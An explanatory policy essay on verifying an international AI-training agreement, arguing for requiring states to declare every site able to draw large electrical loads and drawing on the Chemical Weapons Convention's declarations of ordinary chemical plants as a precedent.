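# Declaring every large electricity consumer under an AI agreement

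## Why an AI agreement might ask about smelters and steel mills

An international agreement limiting the training of artificial intelligence (AI) could require each state to report every site that can draw more than a set amount of electricity, whatever the site is used for. Under this rule, called a use-neutral declaration, states would list aluminium smelters, steel mills and bitcoin mines alongside large data centres, and inspectors could visit any of them without first accusing anyone of cheating.

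Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, and the chips need a power supply measured in megawatts (MW). A smelter already has that supply. Its owner, or the government behind the owner, could replace some of the smelting equipment with chips. Converting a site from industrial production or crypto-mining to AI computing in this way would not change its power lines or how it is labelled on maps.

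No agreement limiting AI training is in force, and no published draft appears to require members to declare every large electricity consumer. But several groups of researchers have worked out what an agreement on AI training would limit and how its members would check on one another.

### What an agreement would limit, and how states would check

Many proposals limit the computing used to train a model, measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed draft by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need advance approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and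 smaller runs need no approval. The ban would have covered DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

Satellites cannot measure how many FLOP a computer performs, so inspectors have to find and count chips and the buildings that house them. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) names unauthorised training runs and unauthorised data centres as two violations that states would need to detect. At a data centre that a state has declared, inspectors can match chips against an inventory, read activity logs and look for tampering. They cannot do this at a data centre they don't know about.

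*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the work in much the same way and adds that a state that means to cheat will choose the route least likely to expose it. A system of checks is therefore about as strong as its weakest part. Cameras and meters in the declared data centres make an undeclared one more attractive, unless the search for undeclared sites improves too.

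In that search, a declaration is a state's formal account of what it has, and it gives inspectors a list to work from. A state that omits a site it was required to declare has broken the agreement, whatever is inside. Inspectors then visit sites to check whether the declaration is accurate.

Declaring a site matters because it opens the site to routine inspections, which need no accusation. A challenge inspection can go anywhere, declared or not, but a state must first say that it suspects a violation, which states may be slow to do. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which also makes governments declare ordinary chemical plants, allows challenge inspections, but Baker and colleagues note that none has ever taken place.

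### From chips to megawatts

AI hardware is usually measured against the H100, a chip made by the American company Nvidia. An H100-equivalent is the amount of computing power one H100 provides. The chip alone draws 700 watts, and the server, networking and other equipment it needs draw more. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that a data centre with 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts (MW), or 1.2 kilowatts (kW) per chip. Because the 6 MW is rounded, the figure per chip could be anywhere from 1.1 to 1.3 kW.

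The table uses the 1.2 kW figure to estimate the load of clusters of different sizes. It also lists how long each cluster would take to reach MIRI's ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues calculate these times by assuming low-precision arithmetic and chips running at half their theoretical speed, which they call realistic but optimistic.

| H100s in the cluster | Approximate load | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
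|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 120 MW | under 3 hours |
| 10,000 | 12 MW | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | 1.2 MW | 12 days |
| 100 | 0.12 MW | 117 days |
| 16 | 0.02 MW | 2 years |

These times depend heavily on the agreement's limit. If the limit were a hundred times higher, at 10^26 FLOP, the 10,000-chip cluster would need about four months to reach it and the 100,000-chip cluster about twelve days. Under either limit, a site drawing 12 MW could break the agreement in less time than diplomats usually take to settle a dispute, and a site drawing 120 MW could do so within two weeks.

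The loads will also shrink. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the amount of computing chips do per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, a given amount of computing would need roughly 40 per cent as much power after two years. So 1.2 kW is a fair figure for an actual H100 but too high for an H100-equivalent made of newer chips.

Heavy industry uses as much power as the top row, or more. Scher and colleagues compare a data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips to a small city, and say that aluminium smelters and desalination plants have comparable power requirements. At 1.2 kW a chip, 200,000 chips would draw 240 MW. An industrial plant drawing that much could divert a twentieth of its supply to run 10,000 H100s.

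### Patel's aluminium mill

A widely cited source for the idea that someone might actually do this is an October 2024 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast with Dylan Patel, who runs the AI-hardware research firm SemiAnalysis. While discussing how quickly China could build the world's largest AI data centre, Patel said he thought outsiders would not notice it. He argued that China adds so much industry and generating capacity every year that a gigawatt (1,000 MW) is tiny by comparison.

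His example was an aluminium mill in China, which he believed was the largest in the world and drew more than 5 gigawatts. If it stopped making aluminium and started making AI, he said, "I don't know if we could tell," because China could open ten other mills to make up the lost production.

Patel offered this as a conjecture. He cited no study, introduced the 5-gigawatt figure with "I think", and didn't say what ten new mills would cost or how long they would take to build. Getting enough chips would also have been difficult. Five gigawatts would run more than four million H100s at 1.2 kW each. In the same conversation, Patel put China's annual supply at somewhat over a million Nvidia chips, plus fewer than a million of its own. Filling the mill with chips would have taken China's entire supply for about two years, and probably longer.

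A smaller version of the scheme is more plausible. A 100,000-chip cluster, the size Patel described as the largest then in use, would need 120 MW, about 2.5% of the mill's supply. Aluminium output would hardly fall, so nobody would have to build replacement mills to hide the loss. A state would still have to acquire 100,000 chips without foreign governments noticing, but there would be little to see at the site.

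Conversions happen openly, for commercial reasons. In June 2024, the American bitcoin-mining company Core Scientific announced that it would refit some of its mines to host AI chips for the cloud-computing company CoreWeave. This shows the engineering is feasible, but it isn't evidence that anyone has done it in secret.

Researchers who write about verification disagree with Patel less than they might seem to. Scher and colleagues think that large AI sites are hard to hide, because even public satellite images show the transmission lines that feed them. They rate power monitoring as very useful to foreign verifiers for clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, and give it no role for clusters of 1,000 or fewer. But a smelter also needs transmission lines, so an analyst looking for unexplained loads will pass over a data centre disguised as one. Wasil and colleagues include this problem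 among the limits of remote methods, noting that a state could disguise a data centre as another kind of high-energy facility, such as a power plant.

Baker and colleagues accept that a violator might build a data centre inside what looks like some other facility, but they point out that disguise takes money and people, and that each extra accomplice is a possible whistleblower or foreign informant. This is a reasonable answer for a large project in a country where people can talk, but a weaker one where the state controls the plant and the workers' movements. Baker and colleagues themselves call the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes unclear, because it depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are.

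### What states would declare under the published proposals

Inspectors would find it easier to catch a smelter that had switched to running AI if the smelter were already on their list. The published proposals would not put it there, because each starts from AI chips or data centres.

MIRI's draft sets the most exact duty. Each state must find every set of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s and bring it into a facility that the state has declared. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the threshold is well above what a hobbyist owns. Within 120 days the state must hand over a register of the location, type and quantity of the chips in these clusters, with serial numbers where they exist, and it must update the register at least every 90 days. The duty covers clusters that draw as little as about 20 kW, but the register does not list smelters of any size. A smelter without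 AI chips has nothing to register, and an operator hiding chips at a smelter will not register them, so the register cannot be used to tell the two apart.

Baker and colleagues would require organisations that own or use large AI clusters, meaning thousands of high-end chips, to declare what they own and what they do with it, including the models they train. Technical safeguards would keep the contents secret. If inspectors can account for all the large-scale computing, none is left over for a violation. A separate check has to establish that no cluster has gone undeclared.

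They considered tracking electricity instead, but decided that chips were better. High-end AI chips have few other uses, whereas electricity has many, so inspectors who tried to account for power would have to examine a lot of activity unrelated to AI. It is also hard to trace a power station's output to everyone who consumes it. Any rule that covers smelters has to answer this objection, which is strongest against a system that tries to explain every megawatt. Requiring large sites to be listed and opened to inspectors is less demanding, though it still sends inspectors into places that mostly have nothing to do with AI.

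Harack and colleagues also focus on data centres in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025). They judge that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years with a serious effort. One of their schemes would install special-purpose verification hardware in data centres and set up another data centre, vetted by both sides, to run checks without exposing private information. Such hardware can monitor a building only after someone has identified it as a data centre.

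Two of the proposals make some use of electric power. Wasil and colleagues suggest that governments monitor energy, either through grid data obtained by espionage or with devices that measure activity on the grid. An analyst can estimate how much computing a data centre does from the energy it receives. They warn that such coarse measurements may reveal only large violations. The method does not require states to report their large electricity consumers. The estimate also assumes that the energy goes to computers, which is what is in doubt at a smelter.

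Scher and Thiergart come closer to a power threshold, meaning a load in megawatts above which a state must declare a site. They discuss an agreement under which countries would disclose all their medium or large data centres, for example those above 5 MW, but they argue against relying on it. Countries would have to disclose hundreds or thousands of data centres, some of which would house classified government networks, and more than 80 per cent of the electricity that data centres used at the time went to work other than AI. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory onwards and also monitor the construction of data centres. Their 5 MW threshold applies only to data centres, so a state would not have to declare a steel mill drawing 250 MW.

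### The nearest proposal, and the rule itself

The nearest thing to a use-neutral declaration is in an appendix to MIRI's draft, where Scher and colleagues describe how states would find existing chips. They write that inspectors should be able to visit any facility found to be using anomalously high power, which might mean visiting every aluminium smelter to check that none has secretly become a data centre. By the tenth day of the agreement, the international effort would be investigating every site with especially high or anomalous consumption, such as smelters and desalination plants.

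The idea of inspecting smelters as a class has therefore already been published, but the appendix does not require states to declare their smelters. Verifiers would have to find the sites themselves from satellite images, electricity data or intelligence. The appendix also does not define "especially high" in megawatts, and a state that kept quiet about a 300 MW plant would not be breaking any rule.

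The inspectors' right to enter a smelter is also uncertain. The draft's article on chips obliges states to give timely access to "relevant facilities", and lawyers could argue for a long time about whether a working smelter is one. If it isn't, inspectors would need a challenge inspection. In the version of the draft on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, this requires credible information about dangerous AI activities and approval by a majority of the agreement's Executive Council. The state then has 24 hours to grant access. No country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year unless the council changes the limit. These powers are strong when a site is already under suspicion, but they are poorly suited to a general check of smelters that nobody has any particular reason to suspect. A country with more than 20 large industrial sites could also use up its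 yearly quota before inspectors had seen them all.

A use-neutral declaration would fill this gap. Nobody has proposed a text, but one might run as follows, with the "verifying body" being the international organisation that receives declarations and sends inspectors:

> Each party shall declare to the verifying body every site under its jurisdiction that can draw more than the threshold load, whatever the site produces. Each party shall admit inspectors to declared sites for routine visits and report any conversion of all or part of a declared site to AI computing.

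Under this text, a smelter is on the list before anyone considers converting it. It stays on the list after a conversion because the duty to declare depends on the size of the site's electrical supply, which the conversion does not change. A state cannot excuse leaving a plant off the list by saying it thought the plant was an ordinary smelter, because ordinary smelters must be declared too. No state has reason to take a routine visit as an insult, since every large site in every member state is open to one.

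Inspectors would also have a simpler task at a smelter than at a data centre. Baker and colleagues stress that locating a data centre is a long way from establishing what its chips are doing. At a declared smelter, inspectors need to know only whether the site contains a data centre, and Scher and colleagues observe that nobody standing inside a data centre could mistake it for anything else. The difficulty is seeing the whole site, because a smelter that has diverted one-fortieth of its power to chips could hide them in a single building that inspectors do not enter.

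The text would also apply to Patel's replacement mills. If ten new mills split the old mill's 5 GW, each would draw about 500 MW and need its own declaration. The verifying body would then see twice the smelting load on its list and could ask why the country was not producing twice as much aluminium.

The rule does much less against a state that spreads its chips across many sites. Scher and Thiergart consider a training run that would need 100,000 H100s in one place, and divide it among 20 data centres with 5,000 each. They suppose this might cost 30 per cent more, which a government determined to cheat could easily afford. Each site would draw about 6 MW, so a threshold set with smelters in mind would miss them all.

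## How the Chemical Weapons Convention declares factories that make no weapons

Governments already accept a similar duty in another field. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997 and now with 193 member states, bans chemical weapons. Its members had to declare any stockpiles and weapons plants, and each year they also send in a list of ordinary factories that have never made a weapon. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague receives the lists and may inspect most of the factories on them.

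### Three schedules and everything else

The Convention ranks chemicals by how close they are to a weapon. Schedule 1 contains warfare agents such as sarin and sulfur mustard, along with a few chemicals one step away from them. Industry has almost no use for any of these. Schedule 2 contains mostly ingredients for such agents, like thiodiglycol, which chemists can turn into sulfur mustard and manufacturers also use in inks. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which killed soldiers in the First World War and now goes into plastics.

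The more dangerous the chemical, the less of it a site can handle before the state must declare the site. *Frequently Asked Questions*, a guide for companies from India's National Authority for the Convention (NACWC), lists the thresholds. For Schedule 2 chemicals, the threshold is 1 kilogram a year for the most sensitive one, 100 kilograms for a few others and 1 tonne for the rest. For Schedule 3 chemicals, it is 30 tonnes.

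Factories that make none of these chemicals can still fall into a fourth class, the "other chemical production facility" (OCPF). The rules are in Part IX of the Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, available on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. A state must list every site that made more than 200 tonnes of unscheduled "discrete organic chemicals" in the previous calendar year, counting all such products together. The term covers nearly every carbon compound with a definite formula, including acetic acid and ethanol.

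The threshold is lower for chemicals containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, known as PSF chemicals. A site goes on the list if one of its plants made more than 30 tonnes of a single PSF chemical. Sarin contains phosphorus and fluorine, and mustard contains sulfur, so a plant that works with these elements is closer to being able to make weapons than one that makes vinegar.

Part IX exempts sites that make only hydrocarbons or explosives. A refinery of any size that makes only hydrocarbons stays off the list, but one that also makes 300 tonnes of methanol must be declared. When a site is on the list only because of a PSF plant, the threshold for inspection is higher than the threshold for declaration, and inspectors may visit only if the plant made more than 200 tonnes of a PSF chemical. Governments therefore report some small sites that the OPCW has no right to inspect routinely.

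### Why negotiators went beyond the lists

The Convention includes these factories because a government could easily misuse them to make chemical weapons, according to NACWC. A plant that makes pesticides or drug ingredients in batches has reactors, corrosion-resistant pipework and staff used to handling poisons, so a state could switch part of it to making a nerve agent without building a new factory. A rule that covered only listed chemicals would miss this plant until the switch had happened, just as a register of AI chips misses a smelter that does not have any yet.

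How much of the chemical industry to cover was one of the last questions negotiators settled. They had discussed a ban since 1961 and negotiated under a formal mandate since 1983. In June 1992 the committee's chairman, the German ambassador Adolf Ritter von Wagner, submitted a complete draft and defended it in the Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992). He called scope the most difficult question in industrial verification. Some delegations wanted a "deep and narrow" system that examined a few plants closely. Others wanted a "broad and shallow" one, and a third group wanted to cover nothing beyond Schedule 3.

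The Conference on Disarmament's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Chemical Weapons* (1992) lists working papers from some of the countries involved. Australia reported on a trial inspection and surveyed its own chemical industry. Ten countries, including the United States, Germany and Japan, submitted a joint paper on "other relevant facilities" in May. Twelve developing countries, including China, India, Iran and Pakistan, submitted their own text on industry in June. In August, Austria described a trial attempt to identify the "capable facilities" on its territory, a term that describes the underlying worry better than the one the Convention adopted.

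Von Wagner concluded that nobody could work out the right scope in advance, and that settling for only what everyone could agree on would do lasting harm. So he proposed a wide list, with concessions to those who disliked it. The threshold was high, at 200 tonnes. Inspectors would concentrate on PSF plants and have limited access, and governments could ask the OPCW for help compiling their lists. Declarations would begin at once, but inspections of this class of plant would not start until the fourth year, and members could change the plan in the third.

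His argument for the wide list was more about building trust than catching cheats. In the Conference on Disarmament note, he presents industrial verification as steady confidence-building that would greatly reduce the need for challenge inspections. He also ties the wide scope to the Convention's promises on chemical trade, under which members drop restrictions that conflict with its purpose, so countries that opened their factories could expect something in return. An AI agreement that sends inspectors into smelters would probably need a comparable inducement for states with a lot of heavy industry and little stake in AI.

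Since no challenge inspection has ever taken place, the routine system has had to work without that last resort.

### Is the class too broad?

Governments continued to disagree about inspections of OCPFs after the compromise of 1992. Some have wanted more of them, because the most adaptable plants are OCPFs. Others would rather keep inspectors at the sites that handle scheduled chemicals, where the danger is more obvious. In 2024, members were still holding consultations on the selection of OCPF sites (OPCW, 2025).

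It is also unclear whether Part IX, which counts chemicals made "by synthesis", includes ethanol made by yeast. Members decided in 1997 that production of scheduled chemicals includes biological processes, as OPCW's *Industrial Declarations* (2008) explains. That decision does not cover unscheduled chemicals such as ethanol, and "bio-mediated processes" were again on the agenda in 2024.

The best argument against the class is that tonnage is a poor measure of danger. A plant that makes 50,000 tonnes of acetic acid a year is on the list, even though its equipment was designed for nothing else. A small workshop that makes 150 tonnes of assorted speciality chemicals a year and changes its product every few weeks is much easier to convert, but it is listed only if it makes more than 30 tonnes of a single PSF chemical.

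On the other hand, companies record tonnage in their books. If declaration had depended on whether a plant could make nerve agents, engineers would have had to assess every site, and a government that wanted to leave one out could have disputed their judgement. Simple administration was one of von Wagner's main goals. A threshold in megawatts involves the same trade-off. It would cover many sites that nobody would ever convert, but officials would have little room to argue about which sites count.

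### How many factories states declare

By the end of 2024 states had declared 5,502 industrial sites, by the OPCW's count. More than four-fifths of them were OCPFs.

| Class | Declared sites | Sites open to routine inspection | States with declared sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 (warfare agents) | 28 | 28 | 24 |
| Schedule 2 (mainly ingredients) | 457 | 229 | 37 |
| Schedule 3 (bulk chemicals) | 400 | 374 | 35 |
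| OCPFs | 4,617 | 4,441 | 80 |
| All classes | 5,502 | 5,072 | 80 |

The 80 states with OCPFs have 58 each on average, but a few countries account for much of the total. China declared 1,425 industrial facilities for 2014, according to its compliance report, *中国履行《禁止化学武器公约》报告(2015)*. Of these, 1,211 were in the fourth class of China's domestic system, which corresponds to the OCPFs. India declared 602 OCPFs for 2023. If China's number has not changed much, the two countries have about two-fifths of the world's total.

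The residual class also accounts for most of India's declared sites. NACWC's *Declarations* lists 680 sites for 2023: 2 Schedule 1 sites, 36 Schedule 2 sites, 40 Schedule 3 sites and 602 OCPFs.

The same table goes back to 2007, when India declared 360 OCPFs. The number passed 500 within two years and has grown slowly since 2010. India's law implementing the Convention came into force in July 2005, so some of the early rise may reflect officials learning about plants that already existed. If so, the first lists under an AI agreement might have similar gaps, although large electricity users should be easier to find because a supplier bills each one.

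These numbers are the most useful part of the precedent for anyone drafting a use-neutral declaration. Eighty governments, including rivals, report thousands of factories they have no reason to suspect of breaking the rules. An international body with a modest staff maintains the list, and in 2024 its inspectors visited 137 OCPFs, about 3 per cent of those open to inspection.

### What the declaration contains

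The declaration for an "other chemical production facility" (OCPF) is short. Part IX requires the name of the site and its owner or operator, the precise location, the main activities and the approximate number of plants making the relevant chemicals. The state also gives the previous year's output, but only as a range: under 1,000 tonnes, 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, or above 10,000 tonnes. For chemicals containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine (PSF chemicals), it reports the number of plants and an output range for each plant, with an extra band for output under 200 tonnes.

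The state describes what the site makes with codes for broad groups of products, and does not have to name any chemical. The 2022 revision of the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2013) updated the descriptions of these codes to make them more accurate and consistent. A site that makes 11,000 tonnes of one solvent can look the same in a declaration as a site that makes 500,000 tonnes of another.

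Companies that handle Schedule 2 chemicals have to report far more than OCPFs. In India they fill in eight forms a year on past activity, while an OCPF fills in one or two. They identify each chemical by its registry number, state how much they produced, processed, consumed, imported and exported, and forecast the coming year's activity.

The short form is enough because inspectors at an OCPF mainly check that nobody is making Schedule 1 chemicals there, and they can do this without knowing the site's full product range in advance. The declaration only has to tell them where the site is and roughly what they should find. Any member state can also ask the OPCW for the other members' lists, so a government that knows of a missing factory can notice that it was left out. A list of large electricity consumers could be about as brief, with a band of megawatts instead of a band of tonnes.

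The reporting schedule would be worse to copy. OCPF declarations cover the previous calendar year, and states have until the end of March to update them, so a plant that passes the threshold in January may not appear on the list for almost fifteen months. The delay matters little for a factory that will operate for decades, but a large cluster can finish a forbidden training run within months or even days, so a yearly update would often arrive too late.

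### Late, wrong and missing declarations

About a quarter of declarations arrive late. The OPCW (2025) counted 88 states that had facilities or activities to declare for 2023. Of these, 68 met the March 2024 deadline and 20 filed later that year. Another six states, which only had to report that they had nothing to declare, also missed the deadline.

Rich countries have been late too. The United States ratified the Convention in April 1997, and its first industrial declaration was due the following month. More than two years later, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration was still asking for comments on draft rules that would make companies report (*Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*, 1999). A government can declare only what it knows about privately owned plants, and it may need a new law to get that information. Under an AI agreement, the delay might be shorter where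 the state owns the grid, but most drafters would want the domestic law in place before the treaty takes effect.

Late declarations have a limited effect on the accuracy of the list of OCPFs, because most sites change little from year to year. States updated the entries for 99.5 per cent of the sites during 2024, leaving about 23 out of date.

Errors are more common than these figures suggest. Incorrect declarations sent inspectors to sites that did not qualify for inspection in three of the 137 OCPF inspections in 2024. In 108 of the year's 200 industrial inspections, inspectors recommended that the state add information to its declaration.

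Trade in scheduled chemicals better shows how unreliable such reporting can be, because the exporting and importing states each report the same shipments. For 2023, the OPCW found 807 transfers of Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals above the reporting threshold. The two sides' figures disagreed in 567 of them, or 70 per cent, and 89 states were involved. The OPCW treats this mainly as a bookkeeping problem and helps states resolve it.

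Nobody else reports on an "other chemical production facility" (OCPF), so a wrong entry can stand until an inspector visits, and at 137 visits a year most sites wait a long time. A declaration of power use, by contrast, could be checked against the grid operator's own record of the connection.

Syria is the worst known case of a state leaving things out of its declaration. It joined the Convention in 2013 and by the end of 2024 had amended its first declaration 20 times. The amendments added a weapons production facility, four research sites and work on six warfare agents. A special OPCW team had raised 26 problems with the declaration, of which 19 were still unresolved when the government fell in December 2024.

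Syria's omissions concerned its weapons programme, not its ordinary factories, but they are a fair guide to how a dishonest government might treat a list of power users. The duty to declare made each omission a breach and gave inspectors grounds to keep asking questions for ten years, but it did not make the declaration complete. OPCW investigators also blamed Syrian forces for several chemical attacks during that period, so the questioning did not stop the government from using the weapons.

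Members have relied on reminders and offers of help for the more ordinary failures. The OPCW's *Industrial Declarations* describes two decisions by the organisation's Executive Council. In 2004 the council urged states to answer questions about their declarations within 90 days. If the question affects whether inspectors may visit a site, the OPCW sends a reminder after 60 days and informs the council if 90 days pass without a reply. In 2007 the council told states to take the steps needed to file on time, and to warn the OPCW early if they expected difficulties.

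The OPCW has also built software for filing declarations electronically. It regularly reports on how filing is going, most recently in *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). Seventeen years after the council's decision on deadlines, a quarter of states were still missing them. An AI agreement that needs prompt reports would have to attach a consequence to late ones, such as an automatic inspection.

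### Mining blasts and the buildings around reactors

Two nuclear treaties also have states report things that are harmless in themselves. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996 and has not yet entered into force, relies partly on seismic stations to detect tests. These stations also pick up large mining blasts, so the treaty's Protocol invites members to give notice of any single chemical explosion equivalent to 300 tonnes of TNT or more, beforehand if possible, with its place, time, size and purpose.

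In one way, this is closer to the smelter rule than anything in the Chemical Weapons Convention. A quarry has no equipment for making nuclear weapons, and its blast resembles a nuclear test only in the signal that distant instruments detect. Similarly, a smelter resembles a data centre in the heavy power lines visible on a satellite image.

But the notices are voluntary, and they exist to save analysts from investigating false alarms. A use-neutral declaration would also do this, but its main purpose is to deal with conversion, and a mining blast cannot be converted into a nuclear test.

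The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. After the Gulf War of 1991, it learned that Iraq had carried out secret nuclear work at Tuwaitha, a site its inspectors visited regularly. The inspectors had seen the declared nuclear material but had no right to look through the neighbouring buildings. In response, the agency's board approved a model Additional Protocol in 1997. A state that adopts it must by law give the IAEA a map of each nuclear site and a general description of every building there, including its use. Inspectors can ask to enter any of these buildings, usually with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already at the site.

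This rule covers every building inside the fence, whatever its use, and the canteen goes on the map along with the reactor. The canteen is included because it stands next to a reactor, so the rule does not support listing factories that have no connection with the controlled technology. It is relevant, though, to a smelter that hides chips in one of its buildings. If a declaration described the whole site building by building, a new or unexplained hall would stand out, and inspectors could ask to see it.

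### What a smelter shares with a data centre

The comparison with chemical plants is weakest on the point that mattered most to the negotiators, which is how much of what a violator needs is already at the site. A multipurpose chemical plant already has much of what a weapons programme needs, including the equipment and people who know how to use it. A smelter has a grid connection, a substation and perhaps some spare buildings, but the chips, servers, networking, cooling and technicians for a data centre all have to come from elsewhere. A large smelter is therefore much weaker evidence that a country could cheat than a plant making organophosphorus pesticides.

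This makes the rule harder to justify to the companies it covers. Officials could tell a pesticide maker that its own reactors might produce a nerve agent. An aluminium company could reply that its furnaces will never train a model, and that inspectors should look for the chips instead. That is reasonable if governments know where the chips are. If they have lost track of a hundred thousand of them, it becomes useful to know how many places have enough electricity to run them together, and the smelter is one of those places.

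Once on site, inspectors can check a smelter more easily than a chemical plant. Permitted and forbidden production can take place in the same chemical reactor, and inspectors may have to analyse a sample to tell them apart. Part IX allows sampling, but the OPCW did it in only six of its 200 industrial inspections in 2024. Identifying servers takes no laboratory test, so an inspector who can walk through every building of a smelter can establish in a day or two whether it contains any, without learning anything about how the company makes its metal.

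The Convention's access rules would hinder inspections under an AI agreement. At an "other chemical production facility" (OCPF), inspectors concentrate on the plants that make the declared chemicals, and the host state must agree to how much of the rest of the site they see. At a smelter, the same rule would have inspectors concentrate on the smelting halls, where there is nothing to find, and they would need the state's agreement to see the warehouse next door. An AI agreement would instead need to give inspectors a brief look at the production line and firm rights to enter the rest of the site.

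Two other features of the OCPF class would defeat a power rule if drafters copied them. The first is that the class depends on what a site produced last year, so a chemical works that has shut down drops off the list even though its reactors are still there. A closed smelter is an ideal place to hide a data centre, because its power connection is idle and nobody expects it to produce metal, so the duty to declare has to depend on how much power a site can draw. The second is the exemption for hydrocarbons and explosives. The Convention can exempt a site because of its products, since it is concerned with what the plant makes. If an AI agreement exempted smelters, a state could convert one into a data centre and go on calling it a smelter.

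Bitcoin mines fit the chemical precedent better than smelters do. A mine already has halls full of computers and the power distribution and cooling to run them, and Core Scientific's conversions show that an operator can reuse much of this for AI. The Convention handles a similar difference by setting a lower threshold for PSF chemicals. An AI agreement could likewise set a lower threshold for mines, for example a quarter of the load that applies to metalworks. But the duty to declare would then depend partly on what the operator says the site is for, and a state could keep a mine off the list by describing it as something else.

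## Defining a site and what its declaration must say

If an agreement requires every site that can draw more than a threshold load to be declared, its drafters must decide how to measure the load and where a site ends. A state that wanted to hide a data centre would look for loopholes in both definitions. Suppose the threshold is 100 MW, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

### Which megawatts to count

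Drafters could measure a site by its connection capacity (the most power its lines and transformers can deliver), its peak load (the most it drew at any moment in the past year), or its total consumption over the year. The choice hardly matters for a working smelter, because smelters run day and night at a nearly constant load. A smelter with a 500 MW connection might draw about 480 MW all year and use 4,200 gigawatt-hours (GWh), which is well above the threshold on all three measures.

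The measures give different results once the smelter closes. The owner may keep the connection in case metal prices recover, while using perhaps 5 MW for pumps, lighting and security.

| State of the smelter | By connection | By peak load | By yearly consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 500 MW: declared | 485 MW: declared | 4,200 GWh: declared |
| Closed for more than a year | 500 MW: declared | 5 MW: not declared | 44 GWh: not declared |
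| Closed, then runs 100,000 H100s for 12 days | 500 MW: declared | 125 MW: declared, but afterwards | 78 GWh: not declared |

The consumption column uses a threshold of 876 GWh, the amount a 100 MW load uses in a year. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take 100,000 H100s roughly twelve days. A site that did this and nothing else would average only 9 MW over the whole year, so a consumption rule would miss it. A peak-load rule would catch it, but only when the state next reported its peaks, after the model had been trained.

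The connection is therefore the best measure, but its capacity can also be defined in two ways, either as the figure in the owner's contract with the grid operator or as the load the equipment could carry. An owner who closes a smelter has good reason to cut the contract to 10 MW just to save on charges, while leaving every transformer in place. If the treaty used the contract figure, the site would drop off the list even though its equipment could still carry the smelter's load. Equipment ratings overstate the load somewhat, since large plants keep a spare transformer, but this matters only for sites near the threshold.

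Drafters also need a rule for removing sites from the list. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, if a state files nothing about a listed "other chemical production facility" (OCPF), the OPCW assumes that the factory is still operating as before and keeps it on the list until the state asks for its removal. This has sent inspectors to factories that had stopped production, visits the OPCW regards as unnecessary. An AI agreement could keep the same default with far fewer unnecessary visits, because a closed smelter with a live power connection is one of the places inspectors would most want to see. The site could come off the list once its owner had removed the transformers and an inspector had confirmed their removal.

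### Where the site ends

If a site's boundary is drawn too tightly, an owner could divide a 500 MW plant into six plots of 83 MW each and declare none of them. A recent model for drafters is Senator Bernie Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a US bill that would stop companies building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passes certain safety, labour and environmental laws. The bill treats buildings and equipment as one data centre if they stand on a single site, or on "contiguous, adjacent, or otherwise connected sites", and the same company owns or operates them. Parent companies and subsidiaries count as the same company. The definition applies whether the facility has one occupant or several.

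This deals well with the six plots, but a smelter would still escape. The bill has two tests for what makes a site an AI data centre, and either is enough. A site qualifies if someone uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale". It also qualifies if its rated capacity or peak load exceeds 20 MW and it has certain computing equipment: either server racks that can each receive at least 20 kW, or a system that cools hardware with liquid. A working smelter runs no AI models, so it fails the first test. It has 25 times the necessary power for the second but no server racks. (Smelters often use water to cool the rectifiers that convert their current, and a very literal reader might call those hardware components, but a court would probably take the phrase to mean computers.)

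The definition suits the bill's purpose. Sanders wants to stop construction, and an owner who began filling a smelter with racks would be building an AI data centre. But officials would have no earlier record of the smelter, because the Energy Secretary's required quarterly reports would cover only AI data centres. An operator could also avoid the equipment test by filling a hall with racks of sixteen air-cooled H100s. At 1.2 kW per chip, each rack would draw just over 19 kW, which is too little to meet the test. The government would then have to show what the chips were being used for.

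A use-neutral declaration can keep Sanders's boundary and drop the equipment test. The boundary still has a weakness because it depends on ownership. A smelter's owner could sell a warehouse and the land under it to an apparently unrelated company, which would fill it with 10,000 chips and draw 12 MW through the smelter's substation. On paper this would be a separate site, well below the threshold. The OPCW's definition of a "plant site" might give the same result, because it covers one or more plants under a single operational control, along with shared facilities such as workshops, utilities and warehouses.

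The remedy is to follow the electricity as well as the ownership. A workable definition might read:

> A site is all land, buildings and equipment that receive power through the same substation or private supply, whoever owns them, together with any adjoining property under common ownership or control.

Under this wording, the sold warehouse remains part of the smelter's site because its power still comes from the smelter's substation. If the buyer installs a separate grid connection, the warehouse becomes a new site. The smelter's next declaration would then omit the warehouse, and inspectors could ask what had happened to it.

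The electrical test needs its own limits, because some substations serve both a smelter and the neighbouring town, and a treaty declaration should not have to list the town's small businesses. Drafters could leave out customers who take less than 1 MW. In an industrial park, the operator could file one entry that names each tenant above that level.

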